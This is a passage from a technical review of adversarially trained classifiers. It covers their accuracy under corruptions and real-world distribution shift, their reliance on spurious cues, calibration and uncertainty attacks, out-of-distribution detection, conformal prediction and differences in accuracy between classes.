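|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

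The data set also matters. Tuning turned the loss on ImageNet pictures into a gain of less than one point, compared with a gain of almost nine on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result is close to a tie, because the gain is so small and comes from the best of several budgets.

The norm seems to matter less. ℓ2 training did slightly better in this table and in Croce and colleagues' collection, but the ℓ2 budget there is also the weaker threat, so the ℓ2 models kept more of their standard accuracy. Yi and colleagues found ℓ∞ training better on CIFAR-10-C, with 73.8% accuracy compared with 71.0% for ℓ2.

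None of these budgets explains why fog and contrast are so much worse than everything else, but the frequencies that make up a picture help explain it. *Low frequencies* are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and *high frequencies* are changes from one pixel to the next. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) filtered out all but the lowest frequencies of each picture, then let more through until the model classified it correctly. Robust models needed fewer frequencies than standard ones, so they depend more on coarse structure. Noise and compression mainly disturb fine detail, which a robust model uses less. Fog adds a slowly varying haze that disturbs the coarse structure, and a robust model makes less use of the fine detail that could compensate.

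Low contrast causes a further problem by shrinking differences in brightness. An adversary with a budget of 8/255 can erase a difference of up to 0.063 between two regions by darkening one and brightening the other, so a robust model may learn to ignore differences that small. A difference of 0.1 survives this attack, but if lower contrast shrinks all differences to a fifth of their size, the 0.1 becomes 0.02, which the model may ignore. Yi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that these corruptions in effect rescale the adversary's changes.

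The frequency explanation does not fit every result. Defocus blur removes fine detail, so it should hurt standard networks more than robust ones. It did on CIFAR-10-C, but with the same blur on ImageNet-C, the robust ResNet-50 scored 17 points lower than the standard one.

Theory is also inconclusive. Yi and colleagues proved that a model whose loss hardly changes near its training pictures also does well on every distribution close enough to the training distribution. But the guarantee covers only shifts about as small as the changes the model withstands, and corruptions usually change a picture much more. The bound also contains the number of pixel values raised to an exponent that grows as 1/ε². For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, that exponent is in the millions, so no training set is large enough to make the bound useful.

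For someone who cares only about accuracy on corrupted pictures, training with random noise takes less compute than adversarial training. Rusak and colleagues added strong noise to half of each training batch, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% and barely changed accuracy on unaltered pictures (75.9%, against 76.1%). ImageNet-C includes noise among its corruptions, but even without the noise types the gain was almost five points. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues reached 85.0% with the same method, slightly more than with their best adversarial training. When they added noise to every training picture, accuracy was only 80.5% because the network adapted to one particular strength of noise, a weakness that adversarial training did not have.

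### New pictures from a similar source

Corruptions are convenient because software can produce an unlimited number of them, but few users will encounter them in exactly this form. Kireev and colleagues cite a finding by Rohan Taori and colleagues that improvements on artificial shifts do not necessarily carry over to real ones.

Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on two newer sets of pictures. CIFAR-10.1 is a fresh sample meant to resemble the original test set, and CINIC-10 takes pictures of the same ten classes from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 were also more accurate on unattacked pictures from both new sets.

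That correlation is among robust models, so it does not show that any of them beats a standard model. The more robust models in the collection are also more accurate on CIFAR-10, so they would probably do better on similar pictures anyway. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022), Taori and colleagues and a later group examined over two hundred models of many kinds under very similar conditions. Taori and colleagues included some robust models among those they tested on ImageNet, and Croce and colleagues describe their own conclusions as qualitatively the same.

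Matched pairs give a more direct answer. Liu and colleagues trained robust versions of several ImageNet architectures at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and compared them with standard versions, most of which other groups had published. These are the results for a ResNet, a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer (ViT):

| Test pictures | ResNet-50, standard / robust | ConvNeXt-L, standard / robust | ViT-B, standard / robust |
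|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% / 66.1% | 84.3% / 78.1% | 75.8% / 73.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new sample) | 63.3% / 53.0% | 74.2% / 66.2% | 61.6% / 60.4% |
| ObjectNet (random backgrounds and viewpoints) | 17.9% / 9.1% | 27.1% / 17.7% | 13.2% / 12.7% |
| ImageNet-V (difficult viewpoints) | 12.5% / 7.5% | 22.0% / 12.8% | 13.3% / 9.4% |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 35.4% / 40.3% | 53.5% / 59.4% | 32.8% / 50.7% |
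| Stylized-ImageNet (artificial textures) | 7.4% / 13.2% | 23.9% / 25.2% | 10.9% / 22.2% |

In all nine such pairs of ResNets, ConvNeXts and ViTs, the robust version was less accurate than the standard one on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V. On ImageNet-V2, the loss was about what one would expect from the robust version's lower standard accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy there, and the robust one kept 80%. The difference was much larger on ObjectNet, where the standard network kept 24% and the robust one kept 14%.

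The same figures show how a correlation can mislead. Robust ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 53.0%, 57.7% and 60.0% on ImageNet-V2, the same order as on ImageNet. Yet the best of them scored lower than the smallest standard ResNet, which scored 63.3%.

When the style of the pictures changed, robust models were more accurate than standard ones in all nine pairs on Stylized-ImageNet and in eight on ImageNet-R. A cartoon of a dog has the shape of a dog without the texture of fur, so a model that depends less on fine texture loses less accuracy. ImageNet-R is a real-world shift, since people made its drawings and no software altered them. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that robust features generalise poorly to real-world shifts is therefore too broad. The transformer's 18-point lead on ImageNet-R probably exaggerates the benefit of robust training, though. The same architecture scored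 49.8%, within a point of the robust version, after *self-supervised* pre-training, in which a network learns from pictures without labels.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of robust models on changed data, measured how well adversarial robustness survives 23 shifts in the data and six changes in the type of attack. Across 706 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, robustness on the original data had an almost perfect linear relation to robustness on shifted data. Someone choosing between two robust models can therefore usually rely on the ordinary benchmark. The trend has no bearing on whether robust models are more accurate than standard ones when nobody attacks, because standard models have practically no robust accuracy on either kind of data.

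Text classifiers may benefit more than image classifiers. Yi and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model, to several tasks while attacking the numerical representations of its input words. They then tested it on text from another source. For example, they trained it on short film reviews by critics and tested it on long ones by ordinary viewers. ℓ∞ training gave a better score than standard training in seven of eight such tests, by 0.5 to 5.6 points, and usually had little effect on scores for text from the original source. With little loss of standard accuracy to offset it, a modest gain in stability can improve scores on text from a new source.

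### How robust training can favour a misleading cue

ObjectNet removes the usual link between an object and its surroundings, and the robust networks lost more accuracy on it than their standard accuracy predicts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that robust training makes a model rely more on an object's surroundings. They distinguish *core features*, which determine the correct answer, from *spurious features*, which merely correlate with it in the training data.

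Their argument uses linear regression. The output y is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise, all features follow a normal distribution, and the model predicts y with weights θ. The adversarial loss then has a simple form:

1. An adversary with budget ε can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖*. The size ‖θ‖* depends on the threat model. It is the largest single weight for ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of all the changes), the Euclidean length of the weights for ℓ2 attacks, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks.
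2. The adversary pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. If the error was e, the worst squared error is (|e| + ε‖θ‖*)².
3. The errors are normal with some standard deviation σ, so e² averages σ² and |e| averages about 0.8σ. The expected loss is therefore σ² + 1.6εσ‖θ‖* + ε²‖θ‖*².

Standard training minimises σ² alone and puts no weight on the cue, because the core features already contain all the available information about y. Robust training must also keep ‖θ‖* small. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, spreading the weight over more features can achieve this, so putting some weight on a cue that is nearly as informative as the core feature can help.

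An example with two features makes the effect visible. Let the core feature have variance 1, let y equal the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the cue have a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature. Minimising the loss above at ε = 0.5 gives these weights. The last two columns are squared errors without an attack, first with the cue still informative and then with a cue that has become unrelated to everything else:

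| Training | Weight on core feature | Weight on cue | Error, cue intact | Error, cue broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ℓ1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| ℓ2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ℓ∞, cue on three times the scale | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

After ℓ2 training, the error looks low while the cue still predicts the label, but it rises almost sixfold when the cue no longer does. ℓ1 training does even worse, although an ℓ1 budget of 0.5 lets the adversary change the input less than an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 does.

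Under ℓ∞ attacks, spreading the weight across features doesn't help, because the sum of the weights stays the same and the adversary can change every feature at once. Each unit of weight adds the same vulnerability wherever it is placed, so the weight goes to the feature that predicts y best per unit. Tripling the cue makes it more predictive per unit of weight, because a weight of 0.11 on the enlarged cue has the same effect as 0.32 on the original, while the adversary's budget stays the same. In this example, the cue receives some weight once its scale times its correlation with the core feature exceeds 1, which requires a scale above 1.11. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core features and three cues.

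The model favors standard training by assuming that it ignores the cue completely. Real networks of both kinds use backgrounds, so the practical question is which kind uses them more. Moayeri and colleagues compared standard ResNets with 20 robust ones, which covered five budgets for each norm. On ImageNet-C, which damages both objects and backgrounds, all the models kept roughly the same share of their standard accuracy. On ObjectNet, the robust models kept a smaller share than the standard ones, but ObjectNet also changes viewpoints and rotations, so this test cannot isolate the effect of the background.

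Two other data sets can show how much a model relies on the background, because their makers cut out objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 has one version with backgrounds from other pictures of the same class and another with backgrounds from random classes. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures the model's reliance on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger drop than the standard networks. The drop was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

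The Waterbirds set contains land birds and water birds, and in 95% of its training pictures the background matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new last layer on each network's fixed features and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched pictures. The accuracy gap was larger than the standard network's in all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models. In both tests, the gap generally grew with the budget. The ℓ2 results are consistent enough to take seriously. The ℓ∞ results, five out of ten models in one test and six in the other, are what we would expect if ℓ∞ training made no difference.

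These findings are consistent with the advantage on drawings. Texture is also a misleading cue, but it lies in fine detail that small changes can disturb, so robust training discourages it. A background covers much of the picture and takes a large change to disguise. Moayeri and colleagues confirmed that such a cue can help under attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red for five classes and green for the other five. The networks were more accurate when the tint was more reliable, and the gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as without one.

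### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on the cue

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which ℓ∞ attacks during training make a model rely less on a cue. Their data have two classes, +1 and −1. The core feature always points to the correct class, and the cue does so with probability ζ. Each feature has a *separability*, the squared distance of its class average from zero, measured in units of its noise. They tested each model on data in which the cue is right only half the time, so relying on it can only do harm.

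Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change with the model. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with two stages. They fit a linear classifier to the original data, attack every training example once using that classifier, and fit a second classifier to the attacked examples. With a small budget, the outcome depends on the norm, on ζ and on which feature is easier to separate:

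| Cue in the training data | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately reliable | Often less reliance on the cue | No consistent benefit |
| Very reliable, core feature easier to separate | Less reliance on the cue | No consistent benefit |
| Very reliable, cue easier to separate | More reliance on the cue | More reliance on the cue |

A rough calculation explains the ℓ∞ column. Suppose that both features have a class average of 1 and that the cue is right 70% of the time. The cue's average strength in favour of the correct class is then only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from both features, which lowers the core feature by 10% and the cue by 25%, so the second classifier shifts weight towards the core feature. If the cue is instead right 95% of the time and has a class average of 2, the attack lowers its strength by only 6%, from 1.8 to 1.7, and the classifier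 shifts weight towards the cue.

An ℓ2 attack instead moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The first classifier gives an unreliable cue a low weight, even relative to the cue's average strength. The attack therefore mostly weakens the core feature, which makes the cue relatively more useful.

This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues where the two papers cover the same cases. A cue with larger values relative to its noise is also easier to separate, and both papers find that ℓ∞ training favours such a cue when it is reliable enough. Wang and colleagues also find cases where the opposite happens, which may be one reason the ℓ∞ models showed no clear pattern on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds.

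All of their experiments use a linear classifier on synthetic data with two features. Full adversarial training gave the same pattern as the two-stage version. But the budget in their calculations was 0.01, at most a fiftieth of a feature's class average, so the shifts in reliance are likely to be small. Applying the result to photographs would also require measuring how separable a background is compared with the object in front of it, which Wang and colleagues say remains difficult.

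## Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and its *confidence* is the probability of the class it picks. People often use this number to decide which answers to trust and which to check by hand. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pictures where its confidence is 80%. It is *overconfident* if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and *underconfident* if its confidence is lower.

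### Measuring and correcting calibration

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups the test pictures into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of pictures. This is the calculation for an invented model with 1,000 test pictures:

| Confidence | Pictures | Classified correctly | Difference | Contribution to the ECE |
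|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 70% | 30 points | 6.0 points |
| 60% | 300 | 85% | 25 points | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 500 | 97% | 7 points | 3.5 points |

The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 17%. Because the model is underconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its accuracy (88%) minus its average confidence (71%). A low ECE does not make confidence useful for finding mistakes. A model that is right 88% of the time and has 88% confidence on every picture has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

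*Temperature rescaling* corrects a model that is generally too confident or not confident enough. It divides every score s by a constant T, the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(s_c / T) / Σ exp(s_k / T), summed over all classes k

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, the confidence is 67% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The best T minimises the calibration error on labelled pictures, and a value below 1 means the model was underconfident.

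### Robust models are usually underconfident

Croce and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models in their collection, using 15 bins. The average was 21%, compared with 4% for the standard model. All but one of the robust models were underconfident. The exception was trained to keep images as far as possible from the boundary between classes, with no fixed limit on perturbation size. Rescaling the models' outputs removed most of the difference between robust and standard models.

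The worst model, a network by Pang and colleagues, had an ECE of 70%. Adversarial training is probably not the main cause. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) found that a design by Pang's group, which normalises the network's features, also gave unusually low confidence after standard training.

Most ℓ2-robust models were also underconfident. They were generally worse calibrated than the standard model, with two exceptions. One had an ECE of 1.41% before rescaling, compared with 3.71% for the standard model. The other's ECE was only slightly lower than the standard model's after rescaling, at 1.00% compared with 1.11%.

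*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with a signed version of the ECE, which counts overconfidence and underconfidence in opposite directions. On unaltered pictures, 14 of 15 robust CIFAR-10 models and seven of eight robust ImageNet models were underconfident. (The printed formula has its sign reversed, but the results only make sense if read as underconfidence.) One CIFAR-10 model was right 92% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 60%.

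They also give a theoretical reason, for two classes A and B:

1. Suppose that an input belongs to class A with probability z. Standard training with unlimited data minimises its loss by giving A the probability z, which is perfect calibration.
2. Now let an adversary lower the probability of whichever class is correct by β. If the model gives A the probability α, its expected loss is −z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β).
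3. This loss is lowest at α = z − β(2z − 1), which is closer to ½ than z is.

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the best α is 0.74, so the model is underconfident by 16 percentage points. The calculation holds β constant, but in a real network β depends on the weights, and no attack can raise a probability of 0.95 by 0.2. The calculation therefore explains the direction of the error better than its size.

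### A conflicting result and a probable mistake

Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust models with standard models of the same architectures and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, they report a mean ECE of 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the standard ones.

The second figure cannot be right under the usual definition. In any bin, the difference between confidence and accuracy is at most the distance of the confidence from 100% plus the distance of the accuracy from 100%. Averaging over the bins gives

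ECE ≤ (1 − accuracy) + (1 − average confidence)

Most of the standard models were about 95% accurate. A model that accurate can have an ECE of 0.67 only if its average confidence is at most 38%, yet Grabinski and colleagues describe standard models as highly confident in all their predictions. With an average confidence of 97%, the ECE could be no higher than 0.08. Their general formula also allows a root-mean-square version, but that could not exceed 0.29 at the same accuracy and confidence.

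The results under attack also suggest a mistake. PGD reduced the standard models' accuracy from about 95% to almost zero, which should have raised a confident model's ECE from near zero to near 1. But the reported mean rose only from 0.67 to 0.68.

The figure for robust models is more believable because it is close to Croce and colleagues' 21%, and the signed errors of Ledda and colleagues' 15 CIFAR-10 models also average 0.19. So standard models are better calibrated on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Under strong attack, robust models must be better calibrated, since standard models are then confident and nearly always wrong.

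Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as a model's average confidence on the pictures it gets wrong. This was consistently lower for robust models, so the title's claim that they are less overconfident still holds under that definition. But any model that lowers its confidence on everything will do well on this measure. The invented model in the table looks suitably cautious, with an average confidence of 54% in its wrong answers, even though it is badly underconfident.

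*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) relates calibration to the smallest ℓ2 change that flips a model's answer on each input. According to Grabinski and colleagues, the paper found that standard models are poorly calibrated on the inputs that are easiest to attack. This finding compares inputs to the same model, so it does not imply that a robust model will be better calibrated overall.

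### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Rescaling can correct a general lack of confidence cheaply, so it often matters more whether a model is more confident when it is right. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Grabinski and colleagues report these values for CIFAR-10 networks:

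| Network | Unaltered pictures | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.896 | 0.094 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.852 | 0.959 |
| ResNet-18, robust, with modified downsampling | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 0.933 | 0.278 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.885 | 0.964 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust, with learnable activations | 0.897 | 0.976 |

On unaltered pictures, the standard networks' confidence was slightly better than the robust networks' at separating right answers from wrong ones. The standard model also did best on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Under PGD attacks, the standard networks were more confident when wrong than when right, although they had so few right answers that the exact values mean little. The robust networks' confidence was still very informative under these attacks.

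Two of the robust networks have modified designs. One filters out high frequencies when it shrinks its internal images, and the other learns the shape of its activation functions. Both separated correct predictions from incorrect ones better than the ordinary robust network of the same architecture. With only one example of each design, this is only a hint that the design matters.

On corrupted pictures, robust models also tended to separate right from wrong answers better than standard ones. The exceptions were fog and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, which include the corruptions that reduced robust models' accuracy the most.

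Higher robust accuracy does not guarantee more informative confidence. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many forms of adversarial training, using the same architectures and data augmentation for each. They tested each model as a *selective classifier*, which declines to answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Several methods improved robust accuracy but made uncertainty less reliable for ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong. As a result, the models gave more of their remaining wrong answers instead of declining.

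Sournac and colleagues propose training for both robustness and useful uncertainty. Their network produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to that amount gives the class's score, and the class's probability is its score divided by the total of all the scores. For three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 82%, 9% and 9%, while no evidence for any class gives 33% each. Training penalises large changes in the logarithms of the scores under attack, which limits how far an adversary can shift either the probabilities or the total evidence. They report a better balance between the two goals than earlier adversarial training methods achieved.

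Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) address underconfidence more directly in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*. They search for altered inputs that expose it and add these to the training data alongside adversarial examples.

### Attacks on the confidence itself

An adversary may want to change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Raising confidence can get a doubtful case past human review, and lowering it can send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Ledda and colleagues tested both attacks on robust models, using 150-step PGD with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

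Underconfidence gave some protection against the attack that raises confidence. Nine of the 15 CIFAR-10 models were still underconfident after it. On ImageNet, the four newer and larger networks were almost calibrated or slightly underconfident after the attack, but the four ResNets became overconfident by 12 to 28 points. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training can defend against these attacks. One CIFAR-10 model seemed almost immune, but they warn that this result is unreliable because the model's design probably blocks gradient-based attacks.

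### How miscalibration can look like robustness

AutoAttack includes a second loss because extreme confidence can make an attack on the cross-entropy loss fail, even when the model is no more robust. Dividing the model's scores by a low temperature T is enough to cause this failure. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class 4 higher than the other. At T = 1, its confidence is 98.2%. A small change to the input that narrows the difference to 3 lowers the confidence to 95.3%, so the attack's progress is measurable. At T = 0.1, both confidences are so close to 100% that a computer typically rounds them to the same number, and the progress can no longer be measured.

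Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this with text classifiers, where the adversary replaces words or characters. Some of their models became extremely confident because of gradient normalisation, a step in certain training methods. To test whether the apparent robustness was real, they calibrated a copy of each model, attacked the copy, and tried the resulting texts on the original. These are accuracies on short film reviews, under one attack that replaces words:

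| Model | Unaltered | Attacked directly | Attacked through a calibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.96% | 20.42% | – |
| Standard, rescaled to extreme confidence | 88.96% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| Standard, with gradient normalisation | 88.56% | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| Adversarial | 88.24% | 26.70% | – |
| Adversarial, with gradient normalisation | 88.59% | 64.45% | 25.20% |

The second row is the clearest case. Rescaling cannot change any of the model's answers, so the same altered texts fool it before and after, yet its measured accuracy under attack almost tripled. In the last row, adversarial training seemed to add 44 points of robustness but actually added only about five.

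Extreme underconfidence can hide adversarial examples too, because it makes all the probabilities nearly equal. The effect was smaller, but ordinary calibration did not remove it, so Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which the attack worked best.

A high temperature during *training* produced some real robustness. At T = 200, accuracy under the same attack, measured through a calibrated copy, rose from 21.36% to 31.49%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by one point. Raina and colleagues suggest that the network compensates for the high temperature by pushing the scores of different classes further apart.

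### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A CIFAR-10 classifier has to choose one of its ten classes even when the picture shows a house number. Ideally its confidence would be low for such pictures, so that a threshold could detect them, a task called *out-of-distribution detection*. Here the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

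Croce and colleagues tested how well their CIFAR-10 models detected unfamiliar inputs, using pictures from CIFAR-100, SVHN and a collection of textures. Models trained in various ways for ℓ∞ robustness were worse at this than standard models. Extra training data could help standard models but did not help robust ones similarly. ℓ2-robust models were generally about as good as standard ones. One ℓ2 model, by Augustin and colleagues, was better because its training also penalised high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, including attacked ones.

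Ledda and colleagues tested six ℓ∞-robust WideResNets, measuring uncertainty by the spread of all ten class probabilities. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 for pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble the CIFAR-10 ones. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, and five of the six models did worse on these than on the CIFAR-100 pictures. They suggest that this kind of uncertainty reflects ambiguity between known classes rather than how unfamiliar an input is.

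The three most underconfident of the six models were also the three worst at detecting digits. A model with low confidence on familiar images has less room to lower it on unfamiliar ones, but six models are too few to establish this as the cause.

An adversary can also disguise unfamiliar pictures by altering them to raise the model's confidence. At a budget of 8/255, the AUROC for the CIFAR-100 pictures fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the six robust models and to 0.35, worse than guessing, for the other. Standard models do even worse. Ledda and colleagues found earlier that small changes could make a standard model more confident about unfamiliar inputs than about any familiar one. Robust models are therefore better at detecting unfamiliar inputs that someone has disguised, but standard models are at least as good otherwise.

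### Sets of possible answers

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of classes that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The common "split" version works like this:

1. Set aside some labelled pictures that the model was not trained on.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to the correct class of each one.
3. Find the threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach, for example 0.2.
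4. For a new picture, return every class whose probability is at least that threshold.

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but it requires the new pictures to come from the same distribution as the held-out pictures. An attack breaks this condition. The sets must also be small to be useful, since a set of all ten classes always contains the right one but gives no information.

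Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the pictures used to set the threshold as well. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ∞ budgets and set the threshold on pictures attacked at 8/255. *Coverage* in this table is how often the set contained the correct class:

| Training budget | Coverage, test attack of 2/255 | Coverage, test attack of 8/255 | Average set size, test attack of 8/255 |
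|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 93.0% | 89.3% | 7.97 classes |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 4.38 classes |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 2.71 classes |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 1.11 classes |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 1.46 classes |

With a test attack of 8/255, every model came close to the 90% target. The standard model did so only by including about eight of the ten classes in its prediction sets, while the model trained at 8/255 included fewer than three. Qian and Xing also present a theorem that adversarial training makes these sets smaller, but they state a key inequality backwards and do not derive it, so only the experiments support the claim.

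The last two rows are probably misleading. A weaker attack should make the task easier, but coverage fell to about 70% at 2/255. Qian and Xing used single-step attacks throughout, and their networks may have adapted to that one kind of attack, as some of Mądry and colleagues' did. The model trained at 8/255 had slightly larger sets under the weaker attack (3.01 classes), which is a milder sign of the same problem. The model trained at 4/255 shows no such sign, and its sets were still little more than half the size of the standard model's.

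The design of the comparison also favours robust models, because Qian and Xing set every threshold on attacked pictures. Someone who expects no attack would set thresholds on unaltered pictures, and the standard model could then have the smaller sets because it is more accurate.

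## Differences in accuracy between classes

A model's average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Two measures describe them, and both work for standard or robust accuracy:

- *Worst-class accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the class where it does worst.
- The *relative standard deviation* is the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their mean. Class accuracies of 90% and 70% have a standard deviation of 10 points and a mean of 80%, which gives 0.125. Accuracies of 50% and 30% are equally far apart but give 0.25.

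Researchers call this topic *fairness* or *robust fairness*, but the classes in most of their experiments are things like cats and cars, not groups of people.

### Which classes lose most

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a standard and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has equally many pictures of each class. Robust accuracy here is for a 20-step ℓ∞ attack of 8/255:

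| Class | Standard model, standard accuracy | Robust model, standard accuracy | Loss in points | Robust model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 16.9 | 31.6% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
| Plane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 7.7 | 55.1% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 7.5 | 48.5% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 5.2 | 57.7% |
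| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 4.6 | 53.0% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 | 59.2% |
| Average | 94.2% | 83.8% | 10.4 | 44.7% |
| Relative standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.11 | – | 0.35 |

Adversarial training lowered average accuracy by about 10 points, but the drop was more than 23 points for cats and less than three for ships. Accuracy fell most on the four classes where the standard model did worst. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns on SVHN, with a larger network, with ℓ2 attacks and with randomised smoothing.

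Robust accuracy varies even more, from 17% for cats to 66% for cars. The standard model has the same robust accuracy for every class, but only because it got every attacked picture wrong, so no class has lower robust accuracy than before.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, also found that adversarial training widens the accuracy gap between classes. In their ResNet-56 experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below the average after standard training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training. They point out that standard models are already more accurate on some classes than on others. Xu and colleagues deny this in their abstract, but in their own results the standard model's error on cats is six times its error on cars.

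Adversarial training mostly magnified existing differences between classes. In the table, the error roughly tripled both on cats, from 11.3% to 34.8%, and on cars, from 1.8% to 6.1%. The average error grew by a factor of 2.8, and the factors for single classes ranged from 1.8 to 3.6. Much of the widening is therefore what we would expect from anything that nearly triples a model's errors. This still matters to anyone who needs the model to recognise cats, since it now gets over a third of them wrong.

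Benz and colleagues think the differences come from the data. On CIFAR-10, different architectures had very similar patterns of strong and weak classes, and changing the optimiser or the learning rate hardly altered them. The weak classes tend to resemble another class. Networks often confuse cats and dogs, about equally in each direction. On CIFAR-100, a network confused different kinds of people with one another but almost never with reptiles. Benz and colleagues also trained networks on data that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. The differences appeared with both, so they do not seem to depend on the kind of feature a network uses.

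### How robust training can shift errors onto one class

Xu and colleagues asked whether the unequal losses are only a by-product of lower average accuracy. They answered with an artificial data set in which average accuracy changes little but the accuracies of the two classes still diverge. The classes are equally common, and each of the d features has mean −η in the first class and +η in the second. The standard deviation of each feature is σ in the first class and Kσ in the second, where K > 1, so the second class is more spread out.

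The best linear classifier gives every feature the same weight, with or without an adversary, so training only has to choose a threshold:

1. Add up an example's features and divide by √d. The result averages −√d·η in the compact class and +√d·η in the spread-out class, with standard deviations σ and Kσ.
2. Standard training puts the threshold nearer to the compact class, because examples of the other class stray further from their average.
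3. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε moves both classes towards the threshold by the same distance, √d·ε. That distance is more standard deviations for the compact class, so the attack does more damage there.
4. Robust training compensates by moving the threshold away from the compact class. On unaltered examples, the spread-out class now has more errors and the compact class has fewer.

With d = 100, η = 0.3, σ = 1 and K = 2, the error rates are:

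| Training budget | Unaltered, compact | Unaltered, spread out | Attack of 0.2, compact | Attack of 0.2, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 1.3% | 3.0% | 41.1% | 18.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
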